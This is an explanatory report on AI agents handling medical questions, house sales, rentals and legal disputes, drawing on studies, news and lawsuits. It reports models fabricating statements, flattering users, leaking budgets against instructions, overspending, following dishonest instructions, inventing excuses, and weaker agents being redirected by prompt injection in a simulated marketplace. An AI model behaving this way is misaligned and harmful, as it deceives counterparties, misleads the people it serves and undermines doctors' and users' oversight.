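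Of the 55 patients who tried the system, 49 finished the conversation, which took four and a half minutes on average. They rated how well the system had heard and understood them at 4.25 out of 5, compared with 4.49 for their own doctors. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss a real difference. Talking about death is also easier for people who aren't close to it, and only 20 of the patients qualified because of a serious illness. The other 35 qualified because they were 70 or older.

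In one conversation, however, the system made up diagnostic statements despite the ban. When some very ill patients became tearful, it replied with phrases such as "I completely understand". Clinicians learn to say something like "I can only imagine" instead, because they have not lived through what the patient is going through, and neither has an AI system. The researchers had fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, on 500 artificial conversations, so a larger model might choose its words better. A researcher stayed in the room and a trained physician was available if a patient became distressed, but a person using an agent at home may have neither.

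### Whether to see a doctor

Most health questions are less dramatic, such as whether a headache or a rash can wait. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* tested this kind of decision and found that people did no better with a language model than without one. Each of its 1,298 British participants received up to two of ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They had to choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use, which for most was a search engine or their own knowledge.

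Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher in the control group than among people who used a model.

The transcripts show that relevant information was lost at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66–73% of conversations, partly because users left things out. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Second, when a model did suggest a correct condition, the user still gave a wrong answer about half the time. The models suggested 2.21 conditions on average, only 34% of them correct, and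 users were barely better than chance at picking the correct ones. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

The data come from August to October 2024, so these models are now more than two years old, and newer ones have more medical knowledge. But much of the failure came from how users and models communicated, which more medical knowledge wouldn't necessarily fix. The participants were also healthy people paid £2.25 to take part. Someone in real pain would try harder, though pain and fear could also make them describe their symptoms less clearly.

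One possible remedy is to let the AI system conduct the interview, as a doctor would. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports on a clinic study in which physicians watched every conversation. They never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. This is encouraging, but a user at home has no physician watching the chat. The study also had no comparison group, took place at one hospital and was funded by Google's parent company.

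A complete description doesn't guarantee good advice, either. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. The following month, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published a test of it. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the test as the first independent one. The researchers ran each of 60 case descriptions written by clinicians under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 answers. Three physicians independently decided how urgent each case was.

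The tool rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were and 65% of non-urgent cases as more urgent, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. It did well on the two levels in between. It seemed to favor these middle levels, as if its default advice were to see someone in a day or two.

Underrating an emergency can do far more harm than overrating a minor complaint. If 1,000 people consulted the tool, and 20 had an emergency and 600 had nothing urgent, then at the study's rates it would underrate about 10 of the emergencies and overrate 390 of the non-urgent cases. Those 390 people would lose some time and perhaps the price of an appointment, while some of the 10 could die. Real users bring a different mix of cases than the researchers did, so the actual error rates could be higher or lower.

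ChatGPT Health missed emergencies such as diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) and impending respiratory failure, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*. In both cases, it advised an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. It recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke much more reliably.

Digital Health Insights reports that the tool sometimes identified the danger in its explanation but still recommended waiting. A careful reader might notice the contradiction and go to the hospital anyway. An agent's user is less likely to do so, because if the agent acts on the recommendation and books an appointment for later that week, the user may see only the appointment.

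The test evaluated ChatGPT Health in its first weeks. OpenAI can change the model at any time, so the 52% figure from early 2026 may no longer hold.

### Advice about treatment

Bad advice about treatment is often harder to spot than bad advice about urgency. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) describes an audit for the journal BMJ Open in which Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five popular chatbots ten questions on each of five topics. Experts rated 49.6% of the answers problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic.

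The headline figure probably understates how well chatbots answer ordinary questions. Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026) explains that the researchers chose topics with a lot of misinformation and wrote questions meant to push the models toward bad advice. AI companies object that such questions are unrealistic. Tiller replies that people who already believe in a remedy ask questions this way, according to Futurism's *AI Chatbots Telling Cancer Patients to Try Useless Woo-Woo Treatments*. Both have a point. Around three quarters of the answers about cancer and vaccines were unproblematic, compared with about 40% of those about stem cells.

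The tests date from February 2025 and used the free versions of the chatbots, so they are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. One problem seems likely to persist in newer models because it has more to do with emphasis than knowledge. When asked which alternative therapies are better than chemotherapy, the chatbots warned that such therapies are unproven, but then gave acupuncture, herbal medicine and special diets the same consideration as chemotherapy. Tiller's team calls this "false balance". A patient who dreads chemotherapy could read such an answer as permission to skip it.

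Janopaul-Naylor and Foote warn that a chatbot's sycophancy makes it likely to go along with a patient who wants to avoid surgery, whereas a good doctor would also explain the downsides.

Everyday decisions about medicines can be difficult for models. Adam Rodman, a physician and AI researcher in Boston, told the New York Times that chatbots may be excellent at hard diagnostic puzzles but struggle with decisions such as whether to stop blood thinners before an operation. He thinks this is because doctors don't write down much of their routine work, so models have little text about it to learn from.

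The same article describes an older woman who arrived at a hospital struggling to breathe. Her doctors thought fluid was building up in her lungs and wanted to remove it with a drug. Her relative wanted to follow ChatGPT's advice and give her more fluids, which a consulting neurologist, Benjamin Tolchin, said could have been "dangerous or even life-threatening". Tolchin suspects that the relative had not told the chatbot about the woman's heart failure. The family left and asked for the fluids at a second hospital, which also refused.

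In that case, the chatbot's advice had to go through two hospitals before it could affect the patient. A lawsuit filed in October 2026 describes what could happen without such a check. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old woman who died in February, allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine and encouraged her to hide the change from her doctors. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT. No court has established the allegations.

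Many patients use chatbots to get more help from their doctors, which is much safer than relying on a chatbot for a prognosis or decision. *More than Decision Support* (2026), a study based on patients' diaries and interviews, found that people used language models to organise their concerns before an appointment, keep to the important questions during it, and follow up afterwards. One participant learned from a model how to get a more definite answer from a doctor. Catherine Rawson, 64, told the New York Times that Microsoft's Copilot interpreted her heart test and offered to draft questions for her appointment. Her doctor later confirmed the interpretation.

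Drafting can turn into advocacy, however. Cheryl Reed, a writer in Virginia, concluded with ChatGPT's help that the heart drug amiodarone was causing abnormal results in her blood tests. She asked how to convince her doctor to take her off it, and the chatbot wrote a script that, it said, "gives your doctor very little ground to argue". The doctor was reluctant, because the drug prevents a dangerous heart rhythm, but eventually agreed. Reed may well have been right, but an agent that treats a doctor as an opponent can weaken the doctor's check on the agent's mistakes. A better draft would have presented the blood results and asked about the risks of stopping the drug.

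Dave deBronkart, a patient advocate, asks whether a chatbot is "better than having nowhere else to turn". It often is for someone who would otherwise wait months for a specialist, at least for understanding a test result or preparing for the visit. The case for using one to decide whether to go to the emergency department is less convincing. The British experiment compared chatbots with a realistic alternative, a search engine, and found that the chatbots didn't help.

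### Bills and insurance appeals

An agent can be more useful with the paperwork that follows an illness. In a widely reported case from 2025, a man used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to dispute a US hospital's bill of $195,628 for care in the last hours of his brother-in-law's life. By his account, the chatbot found that the hospital had charged for a procedure and again for its parts, and the hospital eventually accepted $33,000.

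That is a reduction of 83%, but the case is self-reported and people rarely publicise the disputes they lose. US hospitals also set list prices far above what insurers normally pay, and often accept less from uninsured patients who object. A firm letter from a well-informed relative might have achieved much the same, but the chatbot gave an ordinary relative the necessary knowledge of billing codes in an evening.

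There are better statistics on insurance appeals. KFF, a US health policy research group, found that in 2023 insurers selling plans on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace, denied 19% of claims for care within their networks. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of those denials, and insurers reversed their decision in 44% of the appeals. In Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public insurance for older Americans, patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of refusals to approve treatment in advance, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

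These success rates come from the minority of people who appealed, and they probably had stronger cases than those who didn't. But even a much lower rate would make many appeals worthwhile if an agent did most of the work. If an insurer refuses to pay $2,000, an appeal with a 44% chance of success is worth $880 on average, and one with half that chance is worth $440. A person might reasonably decide not to appeal if it would take several evenings. An agent could compare the denial letter with the policy, find the rule the insurer relied on, list the missing records, and track the deadline, which is usually 180 days for a first appeal to the insurer.

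Errors in this work are also easier to catch and correct than a wrong prognosis. The user can check a quoted policy clause against the policy and a billing code against a public list. If the letter fails, many patients can ask for an outside review. The main danger is that an agent trying to win will exaggerate the illness or claim that a cheaper treatment failed when the patient never tried it. The patient would then have made a false statement to an insurer, so the doctor should confirm every medical claim before the letter goes out.

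### Speaking for a patient who can't

A patient who is unconscious or has advanced dementia can't approve anything, so doctors usually turn to a *surrogate*, often a spouse or child, who is supposed to choose as the patient would have. A 2006 review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler found that surrogates predicted patients' treatment preferences correctly only 68% of the time. Surrogates may also feel guilty about the decision for years.

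In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Brian Earp and colleagues proposed further training a language model on material from the patient, such as earlier treatment decisions, emails and social media posts. If the patient later lost the ability to decide, the surrogate and doctors would describe the situation and the options to the model, which would estimate what the patient would want. The surrogate could then weigh this estimate alongside other considerations.

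An older idea was to predict a patient's wishes from surveys of people of similar age, sex and background. Critics said that even an accurate prediction of this kind would fail to respect the patient as an individual. A woman might refuse a ventilator for her own reasons, whatever most women her age would want. In response, Earp and colleagues argue that a model trained on her own words would come closer to her reasons and values, and might also be more accurate.

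They call the system "technically feasible and ethically desirable" in their subtitle. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin calls it neither in the title of his reply. The technical doubt is serious because most people leave thousands of messages about work, shopping and dinner, but hardly any about feeding tubes. A model trained on these messages could learn to sound like the patient without learning what she would choose. This would be especially risky at a bedside, where a relative who reads "I don't want this" in the patient's usual wording may take it for her decision.

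Researchers could test accuracy on people who are still able to answer. They would train a model on each volunteer's writing, give the same hypothetical choices to the volunteer, the model and a relative, and check whether the model predicts the volunteer's answers more accurately than the relative does. Even a model that did well could be wrong about a patient's current wishes, because healthy people often change their minds about what they could bear once they are ill. A model trained on old emails would miss such a change, and so would a relative who remembers a conversation from ten years ago.

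Even a very accurate predictor would not settle who should decide. Some patients would rather have their daughter choose, even if she might choose wrongly, than have software choose correctly. Others would rather spare her the burden. Patients can say which they prefer only while they are well enough, so an agent could ask them then, much as Rahman's system asked patients what mattered to them. They could change their answer for as long as they were able to speak.

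## What happens when an agent bargains over a home?

An agent that bargains over a home faces a counterparty who gains from its mistakes, because the buyer pays every extra dollar the seller receives. A doctor and a patient, by contrast, mostly want the same outcome. A mistake of just 2% on the price of a $900,000 house costs $18,000.

### A house sold with ChatGPT

In early 2026 Robert Levine sold his house in Cooper City, Florida, for $954,800 with help from ChatGPT and without hiring a broker. According to *A man let ChatGPT sell his home* (Angelo, 2026), ChatGPT encouraged him and his wife to list the house for $100,000 more than brokers had advised, suggested which walls to repaint and planned the viewings around Levine's schedule. It also helped to write the listing, choose the day to publish it and draft the contract, according to Inman's *ChatGPT helps Florida seller skip agent, close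 in 5 days*.

Levine still did a lot himself. He prompted ChatGPT at every step, showed the house to 15 potential buyers and dealt with the people who made offers. He also paid a lawyer to review the contract. In terms of delegation levels, ChatGPT informed, recommended and drafted, while Levine spoke to the counterparties and signed.

A man who used ChatGPT to sell his Florida home had five offers within 72 hours of listing it and was under contract after five days. He estimates that he saved about 3% of the price, or roughly $28,000, by not paying a broker. But brokers represented all 15 people who viewed the house, he told Lyden and Peddie (2026) in *How a man used ChatGPT to sell his Florida home*. The real-estate strategist Rob Hahn, quoted in Inman, calls it an ordinary sale by owner, helped by a flat-fee service that puts homes into the database brokers search.

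Two days after Angelo's article, Realtor.com reported an estimate that selling without a broker had cost Levine between $75,000 and $225,000. *A Man Used ChatGPT To Sell His Home* (Conte, 2026) attributes the estimate to Ines Hegedus-Garcia, managing partner at the brokerage where the buyer's broker works. She compared the house with 31 local sales from the past year. It sold for $358.41 per square foot, above the average of $339.20, but she thinks it should have sold for even more because it was in better condition and had a larger lot than many of the others. The photographs had at first led the buyer's side to think it was a fixer-upper.

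Her range already allows for the $28,000 Levine saved, so it implies that a broker could have sold the house for between $1.06 million and $1.21 million, about 17% to 34% more per square foot than the area's average. The lower figure is plausible for a well-kept house, but the upper one seems optimistic when median asking prices had fallen 14.6% in a year. Still, Realtor.com's economist, Joel Berner, also thinks Levine listed too low.

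Both sides have a business interest in the story. Levine runs a consulting firm that advises hotels and casinos on AI, while Hegedus-Garcia's firm depends on people hiring brokers. Levine's account has also changed a little. Angelo wrote that Levine got $100,000 more than brokers had estimated, but in April Levine told Lyden and Peddie that he got almost $100,000 more than one leading broker's estimate.

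One sale through a chatbot can't show whether a broker would have got a better price, because nobody can sell the same house again with a broker. If the prices of similar houses vary by about 10% for reasons researchers can't measure, a study would need to randomly assign about 175 sellers to a broker and 175 to a chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3% difference in price.

Hegedus-Garcia makes two other criticisms that don't depend on comparable sales. ChatGPT's answers about forms and deadlines sometimes didn't apply in Florida, so Levine relied heavily on the buyer's broker, who was working for the other side. She also says that once Levine had five offers, he should have asked every bidder for a best and highest offer by a set date.

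### The price each side would accept

Suppose a seller would accept $900,000 for her house but no less, and a buyer would pay up to $960,000. These figures are their *reservation prices*, the worst price each would still accept. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal. At a price P, the seller gains P − $900,000 and the buyer gains $960,000 − P. These gains always add up to $60,000, so the price only decides how they divide it. At $930,000, for example, each gains $30,000.

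Normally neither side knows the other's limit. If the buyer's agent reveals that the buyer would pay up to $960,000, the seller can hold out for $955,000, which cuts the buyer's gain from $30,000 to $5,000. If the seller's agent reveals that the seller would accept $900,000, the buyer can offer $905,000 and wait. Either leak costs the agent's user $25,000, but the price is still within the user's limit, so the user may think the agent did well.

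Revealing a limit can sometimes help. If the buyer can pay only $890,000 and the seller's minimum is higher, no deal is possible, and their agents would save everyone several weeks by exchanging limits at the start. But the agent that goes first takes a risk, because it can't know whether the other will answer honestly.

Reservation prices also depend on the alternatives. If a second buyer offers $940,000, the seller has no reason to accept less from the first, so the range they are bargaining over shrinks from $60,000 to $20,000. With more bidders, she hardly needs to bargain. If five people with limits of $915,000, $925,000, $940,000, $950,000 and $960,000 bid openly against each other, the price rises until the person with the $950,000 limit drops out. The seller gets about $950,000 without knowing anyone's limit.

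This is why a final round of bidding might have earned Levine more. But sealed final offers usually bring in somewhat less than open bidding, because people bid less than they would be willing to pay, and some buyers withdraw when a seller asks them to compete. Levine's bidders may also have been close to their limits already.

### Agents that reveal too much

Language models have trouble keeping a reservation price secret. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested four small OpenAI models by having each play both sides in 100 negotiations over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. In an earlier study, people who bargained over the same house typically settled at $230,000, midway between those limits. Several models often revealed the seller's limit early, against their instructions.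 With GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, the typical price was $225,000, the least the seller would accept.

Which side was in the stronger position also had little effect on the prices the models agreed to. When the buyer had a good alternative and plenty of time, o4-mini typically settled at $235,000, the most the buyer could pay. When the experimenters removed the description of the house and comparable properties from the instructions, the price in the same situation fell to $225,000. Such details can reasonably affect a house's price, but here they moved it across the entire possible range.

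Buyers' agents also leak private information. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, collected the retail prices of 100 real products, including electronics, vehicles and real estate, and had nine models bargain over a sample of 50 in simulated deals. Each buyer's agent had a budget and an instruction not to reveal it unless necessary. Many revealed it easily, often because the seller's agent asked. When the budget was higher than the retail price, the seller's agent sometimes raised its price toward the budget, and the buyer's agent accepted without objecting. GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and DeepSeek's models did not overpay in this way.

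A large budget also made agents less persistent. They tended to accept the first price below the budget, despite instructions to get the lowest price possible. The average discount differed by almost nine percentage points between budget levels and was generally larger when the budget was small. Part of this difference probably arises because an agent with a budget below the retail price can only buy at a discount.

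Some agents spent more than their budget. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes one that had $500 to spend on an iPhone that typically sells for $1,000 and bought it for $900. Across all budget levels, the small model Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in nearly 12% of negotiations and o3 in just under 3%. If an agent agreed to pay more than the $900,000 a house buyer could afford, the buyer might not get a mortgage for the difference. He could then lose a deposit if the law treats the agent's acceptance as his own.

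An agent can't reveal a buyer's limit if it has never seen it. The buyer could authorise the agent to offer $915,000, wait for the seller's reply and then decide on the next offer himself. Withholding the limit also avoids the risk that a large budget makes the agent bargain less hard. But the buyer would have to answer messages all week, and an agent with access to his mail may find the letter in which his bank approves him for $960,000.

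The buyer's mail probably contains other information that a seller could use. It might show that he starts a new job in August and needs a home by then. A seller's mail might show that she is divorcing, or that she has already bought another house and is paying two mortgages. An agent could easily mention such a fact while making friendly conversation or explaining why it wants a quick answer. The other side would then know that waiting is likely to bring a better price.

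*Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace in which AI agents traded Anthropic employees' belongings. One agent looking for a bicycle told everyone that it had up to $100 to spend. This did little harm because all participants had the same budget, but a home buyer's agent that disclosed its limit this way could cost the buyer tens of thousands of dollars.

### Stronger and weaker agents

If both sides use agents, the price may depend on whose model is better. Zhu and colleagues compared a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with three weaker ones, GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models, in the 39 negotiations in which every pairing reached a deal. Compared with having DeepSeek-R1 represent both sides, giving the buyer a weaker agent raised the price by 1% to 2%, while giving the seller the weaker agent instead lowered it by 7% to 14%.

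The 14% is the fall in the price, though Stanford HAI describes it as lost profit. Profit would fall much further. The study's product list includes a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated cost to the seller of $21,596. At the average discount between two strong agents, about 6%, the seller would make a profit of roughly $3,750. If that discounted price were 14% lower, the profit would be about $170.

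The average price in this comparison was more than $1.4 million, so expensive properties probably account for most of the dollar difference. But the result is less relevant to home sales than this suggests, because the simulation treated a house like any other retail product and gave the seller a wholesale cost, estimated by GPT-4o. A family selling its home has no wholesale cost, and its lowest acceptable price depends on things like the mortgage and how soon it has to move.

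If the 2% did apply to a $930,000 house, a weak agent would cost the buyer $18,600, nearly a third of the $60,000 at stake in the earlier example. But GPT-3.5 was already old when the researchers tested it, and few people would now use such a weak model to buy a house.

Project Deal compared newer models and comes closest to a test with real users. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents wrote listings, haggled and closed deals without asking for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the actual goods.

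Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market in which no goods changed hands. In two of them, it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so both differences were more than 10%. The same broken folding bicycle, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku.

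Users hardly noticed the difference between the models. On a seven-point scale where the middle meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively didn't help. Sellers who did so got more for their goods, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices.

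Anthropic makes money when people want its better models. Its employees are unusually comfortable with AI, were trading with colleagues, and had little reason to care about a couple of dollars. House sellers would care much more about the price, but might still find it hard to tell how well their agent had done. Levine had professional estimates, the prices of nearby houses and five offers, and people still disagree about whether he sold too cheaply.

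### When several offers arrive

An agent choosing among offers can also make a mistake by taking the first one. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which customers' agents looked for restaurants or contractors and received proposals from businesses' agents. The customers' agents chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time in some tests. In most cases, the agents almost never chose the third proposal to arrive.

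In the example with five bidders, suppose the one with the $915,000 limit makes the first offer. A seller's agent with the same habit would accept at most $915,000, when competition could have raised the price to about $950,000. This example may overstate the risk for homes, because the Microsoft study was about customers ordering things like tacos, and few people would wait three days to get those for less. A seller could also forbid the agent from accepting any offer before Sunday evening.

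When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results AI agents received from three to 100, the total value customers got from their purchases, minus the price, fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. But when the search returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible outcome.

Some businesses in the simulation also tried to manipulate the agents with fake awards, invented reviews, or *prompt injection*, which here meant inserting text that looked like a system instruction and told the agent to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts, but prompt injection often led weaker models, including GPT-4o, to send every payment to the manipulating business. In one version, the business falsely warned that competing restaurants had caused food poisoning.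 A dishonest seller could similarly use a property listing to tell AI agents that the other houses on the street have mould.

Offers on a house are also harder to compare than restaurant orders, because the highest price isn't always the best offer. Suppose one buyer offers $945,000 if he can get a mortgage, and another offers $930,000 in cash. If the mortgage falls through, the seller expects to end up with $890,000 after a delay. If q is the chance that the mortgage comes through, the higher offer is worth q × $945,000 + (1 − q) × $890,000 on average. That equals $930,000 when q is about 73%, so the cash offer is better if the seller thinks the chance is lower. The bargaining experiments by Shah, Zhu and their colleagues scored agents on price alone, so an agent that did well in them could still choose the wrong offer here.

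### Honesty toward the other side

An agent can also harm the other party to a sale. Suppose a seller knows that his roof leaks in heavy rain and tells his agent only to "get the best price". He hasn't asked it to lie, but when a buyer asks about the roof, an honest answer will lower the price.

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied how people behave when they can leave the lying to a machine. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and reported each result. They earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the numbers themselves.

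Others had a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it. When participants had to specify which number the machine should report for each roll, about 75% told it to report honestly. When they chose which example data to train it on, about half chose the honest data. When they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy. Köbis and colleagues think this is because the dial let people profit from a lie without spelling it out.

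Telling an agent to "get the best price" is a little like turning that dial toward profit. The comparison isn't exact, because a seller gives the instruction in words. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, only about a quarter asked for cheating, roughly the same share as when they had to write exact rules. But their task was only to report numbers, whereas a seller is asking for help with an entire sale and can easily avoid thinking about the roof.

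A human broker might refuse to hide the leak, partly for fear of losing the licence. Language models refused dishonest instructions much less often than people did in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a study from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. People told to cheat fully when reporting die rolls complied 42% of the time, even though the researchers paid them extra for following instructions, while GPT-4 complied 93% of the time. In a second task, under-reporting income for tax, the rates were 26% for people and 61% for GPT-4.

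These tests used models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. The instructions also openly called for cheating, so the results don't show how a model would act for a seller who never mentions the roof.

Agents sometimes make things up without being asked to. In the study by Shah and colleagues, o4-mini invented an alternative to the deal in 7% of negotiations, compared with 3% for human negotiators, though with only 100 negotiations per model the difference could be due to chance. In Project Deal, an agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog made up a move to a new home to explain its late reply. An agent bargaining over a home would do more harm if it invented another bidder or a recent roof inspection.

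A lie could be expensive for the seller with the leaking roof. Many US states require sellers to disclose serious hidden defects they know about. In Florida, where Levine sold his house, the state Supreme Court established such a duty in 1985 in a case about a leaking roof. If the buyer sues, the seller can hardly defend himself by saying that he never typed a lie, because he knew about the leak.

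The most effective safeguard in the study was an explicit ban on the specific lie in the user's own message, which worked better than a general reminder about honesty. A seller could write, "The roof leaks in heavy rain. Say so whenever anyone asks about its condition." But a seller who writes that is already willing to be honest. For less scrupulous sellers, the company would have to make the agent ask about known defects before it writes the listing.

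Companies may have little commercial reason to do this. In another experiment by Köbis and colleagues, participants saw how each agent had reported past die rolls before choosing one, and they preferred the dishonest agents. An agent that insists on mentioning the leak could lose customers to one that doesn't ask.

### Choosing where to live, and renting

An agent in the housing market can treat people unfairly by discriminating as well as by being dishonest. The US Fair Housing Act of 1968 prohibits discrimination on grounds such as race, religion, national origin and having children. This includes *steering*, where a broker guides people toward or away from a neighbourhood on these grounds. When a client asks whether an area is right for "people like us", a careful broker will suggest looking up the schools and crime figures instead of answering.

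An agent could steer a user toward or away from certain neighbourhoods even if nobody intended it to. It may have access to her name, the languages she writes in and the church she donates to, and its model may have learned to associate such details with particular neighbourhoods. Flight-booking tests by Wu and colleagues showed that models adjust their advice to what they infer about a person. If an agent leaves out homes in certain suburbs, the user sees only the remaining homes and has no way to notice the omission. Researchers could check for this by sending the same request under different names and comparing the lists.

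Sellers can discriminate as well, and an agent could unintentionally help them. Some buyers attach a personal letter to their offer to win the seller over, and an agent might draft one that describes the children opening Christmas presents by the fireplace. The letter would reveal the family's religion and that they have children, and a seller who chooses an offer for either reason could break the law. Many brokers advise against such letters.

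Renters may have more to gain from an agent than buyers because they often have nobody bargaining for them. LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* reports that researchers at MIT expect consumer agents to spread first in markets that already rely on human intermediaries. The researchers also expect people to negotiate over things that weren't worth the effort before, such as a lease. A discount of $75 a month saves $900 a year, which is too little to interest most lawyers or brokers, but an agent could ask ten landlords in an afternoon.

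Each rental application can require proof of identity, pay slips and bank statements. An agent that applies for 40 apartments could send these documents to 40 strangers, some of whom may have posted fake listings to collect this information. If each landlord charges a $50 application fee, the user also owes $2,000. The agent should therefore search and ask questions on its own but get the user's approval before it sends documents or money.

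Who provides the agent also matters. LaMontagne describes a distinction between an agent that belongs to the user and a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends to its visitors. A rental site's agent can easily use the site's data, but it may favour landlords who pay the site and never mention a cheaper apartment listed elsewhere. A user's own agent avoids that conflict of interest, though sites may deny it access. In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked the AI company Perplexity from using its shopping agent on Amazon.

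Many landlords already use software to set rents. Köbis and colleagues mention a pricing algorithm from RealPage, a company the US Justice Department sued in 2024 over alleged price-fixing. A renter's bargaining power comes from being able to rent from another landlord. If the same software sets the rent at all ten buildings her agent contacts, she may have no cheaper alternative, however well the agent bargains.

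## What happens when people let an AI run their legal dispute?

A tenant who can't find anywhere cheaper to live may decide to fight her eviction in court. Mistakes can do more harm there than in bargaining over rent, because she has to meet the court's deadlines and a judge can punish her for filing false papers. Few tenants can afford a lawyer, so many now ask a chatbot.

### Information, drafting and strategy

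The tenant could ask an AI for legal *information*, such as how many days' notice a landlord must give. She could also ask it to *draft* her reply to the landlord's lawsuit, or to suggest a *strategy*, including whether to fight, what to argue and what settlement to accept. She can check a notice period on the court's website and a draft against her own memory of events. Strategy is much harder to check because it depends on predicting what the judge and the landlord will do.

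Most US states forbid people without a licence to provide legal services, an offence known as *unauthorized practice of law*. People may represent themselves but may not have an unlicensed friend represent them. Court clerks and self-help books can legally provide general information that is the same for everyone, but applying the law to one person's facts usually counts as practising law.

A user can go from asking for legal information ("How much notice must a landlord give?") to asking for legal advice ("Is this notice valid?") in a few words, and a chatbot will usually answer both questions. An agent that also emails the landlord's lawyer and argues the tenant's case is doing even more of a lawyer's job.

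*Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes how these bans developed. Some states once let almost anyone practise law. New Hampshire gave the right to every citizen over 21 in 1842, and Indiana gave it to every voter in 1851. Illinois was stricter. In 1841 its Supreme Court rejected a brief because the litigant's representative had no licence, and reasoned that the rule protected litigants from the mistakes of "pretenders". Lawyers gained a commercial reason to support such rules in the late 1800s, when corporations began to compete with them for legal work.

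In 1999 a federal court in Texas held that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that produced wills and leases from a user's answers, amounted to practising law without a licence. Within months the state legislature exempted such programs from the law, as long as they carried a clear statement that they were no substitute for a lawyer's advice.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

A federal case in Illinois could show whether the bans apply to chatbots. Most of this account comes from the complaint that Nippon Life (2026), a US insurer, filed against OpenAI on 4 March. The complaint gives only one side's version, and no court has yet tested its allegations about ChatGPT.

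Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance from Nippon Life through her employer. In 2019 she claimed benefits for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. The insurer paid until November 2021, when it decided she no longer counted as disabled. She sued with the help of lawyers and settled in January 2024. She gave up all further claims in return for a payment, and the court dismissed the case *with prejudice*, meaning she could not bring it again.

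A year later Dela Torre wrote to her lawyer that she wanted to challenge the settlement because it had resulted from errors and missing documents. He disagreed and reminded her that the case was final. Nippon Life alleges that she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT allegedly answered that he was, because his letter invalidated her feelings and deflected responsibility. She fired her lawyers and turned to ChatGPT for legal help.

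If this account is accurate, the trouble began when Dela Torre asked about the tone of the letter rather than whether the lawyer was right about the law. Her next decision depended on the law, and a cold or dismissive letter can still contain correct advice.

She then asked the court to reopen the case, in a motion that ChatGPT allegedly wrote. She argued that her lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page and that she had learned some of the terms only later. Federal courts can reopen a case because of misconduct or new evidence if someone asks within a year, and Dela Torre entered her appearance two days before that year ended. But the rule on misconduct covers misconduct by the opposing party, and she was accusing her own lawyers. The judge refused in February 2025, finding that she was simply having second thoughts.

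Nippon Life says Dela Torre filed 21 further motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements in the closed case. Dela Torre also sued two other companies that February and added Nippon Life to the suit in March. In that suit, the insurer counts another 44 motions and similar papers, plus 14 requests that the court accept disputed claims as established facts. In one motion, Dela Torre demanded proof that the insurer's lawyer, who had asked for more time after an accident, was really injured.

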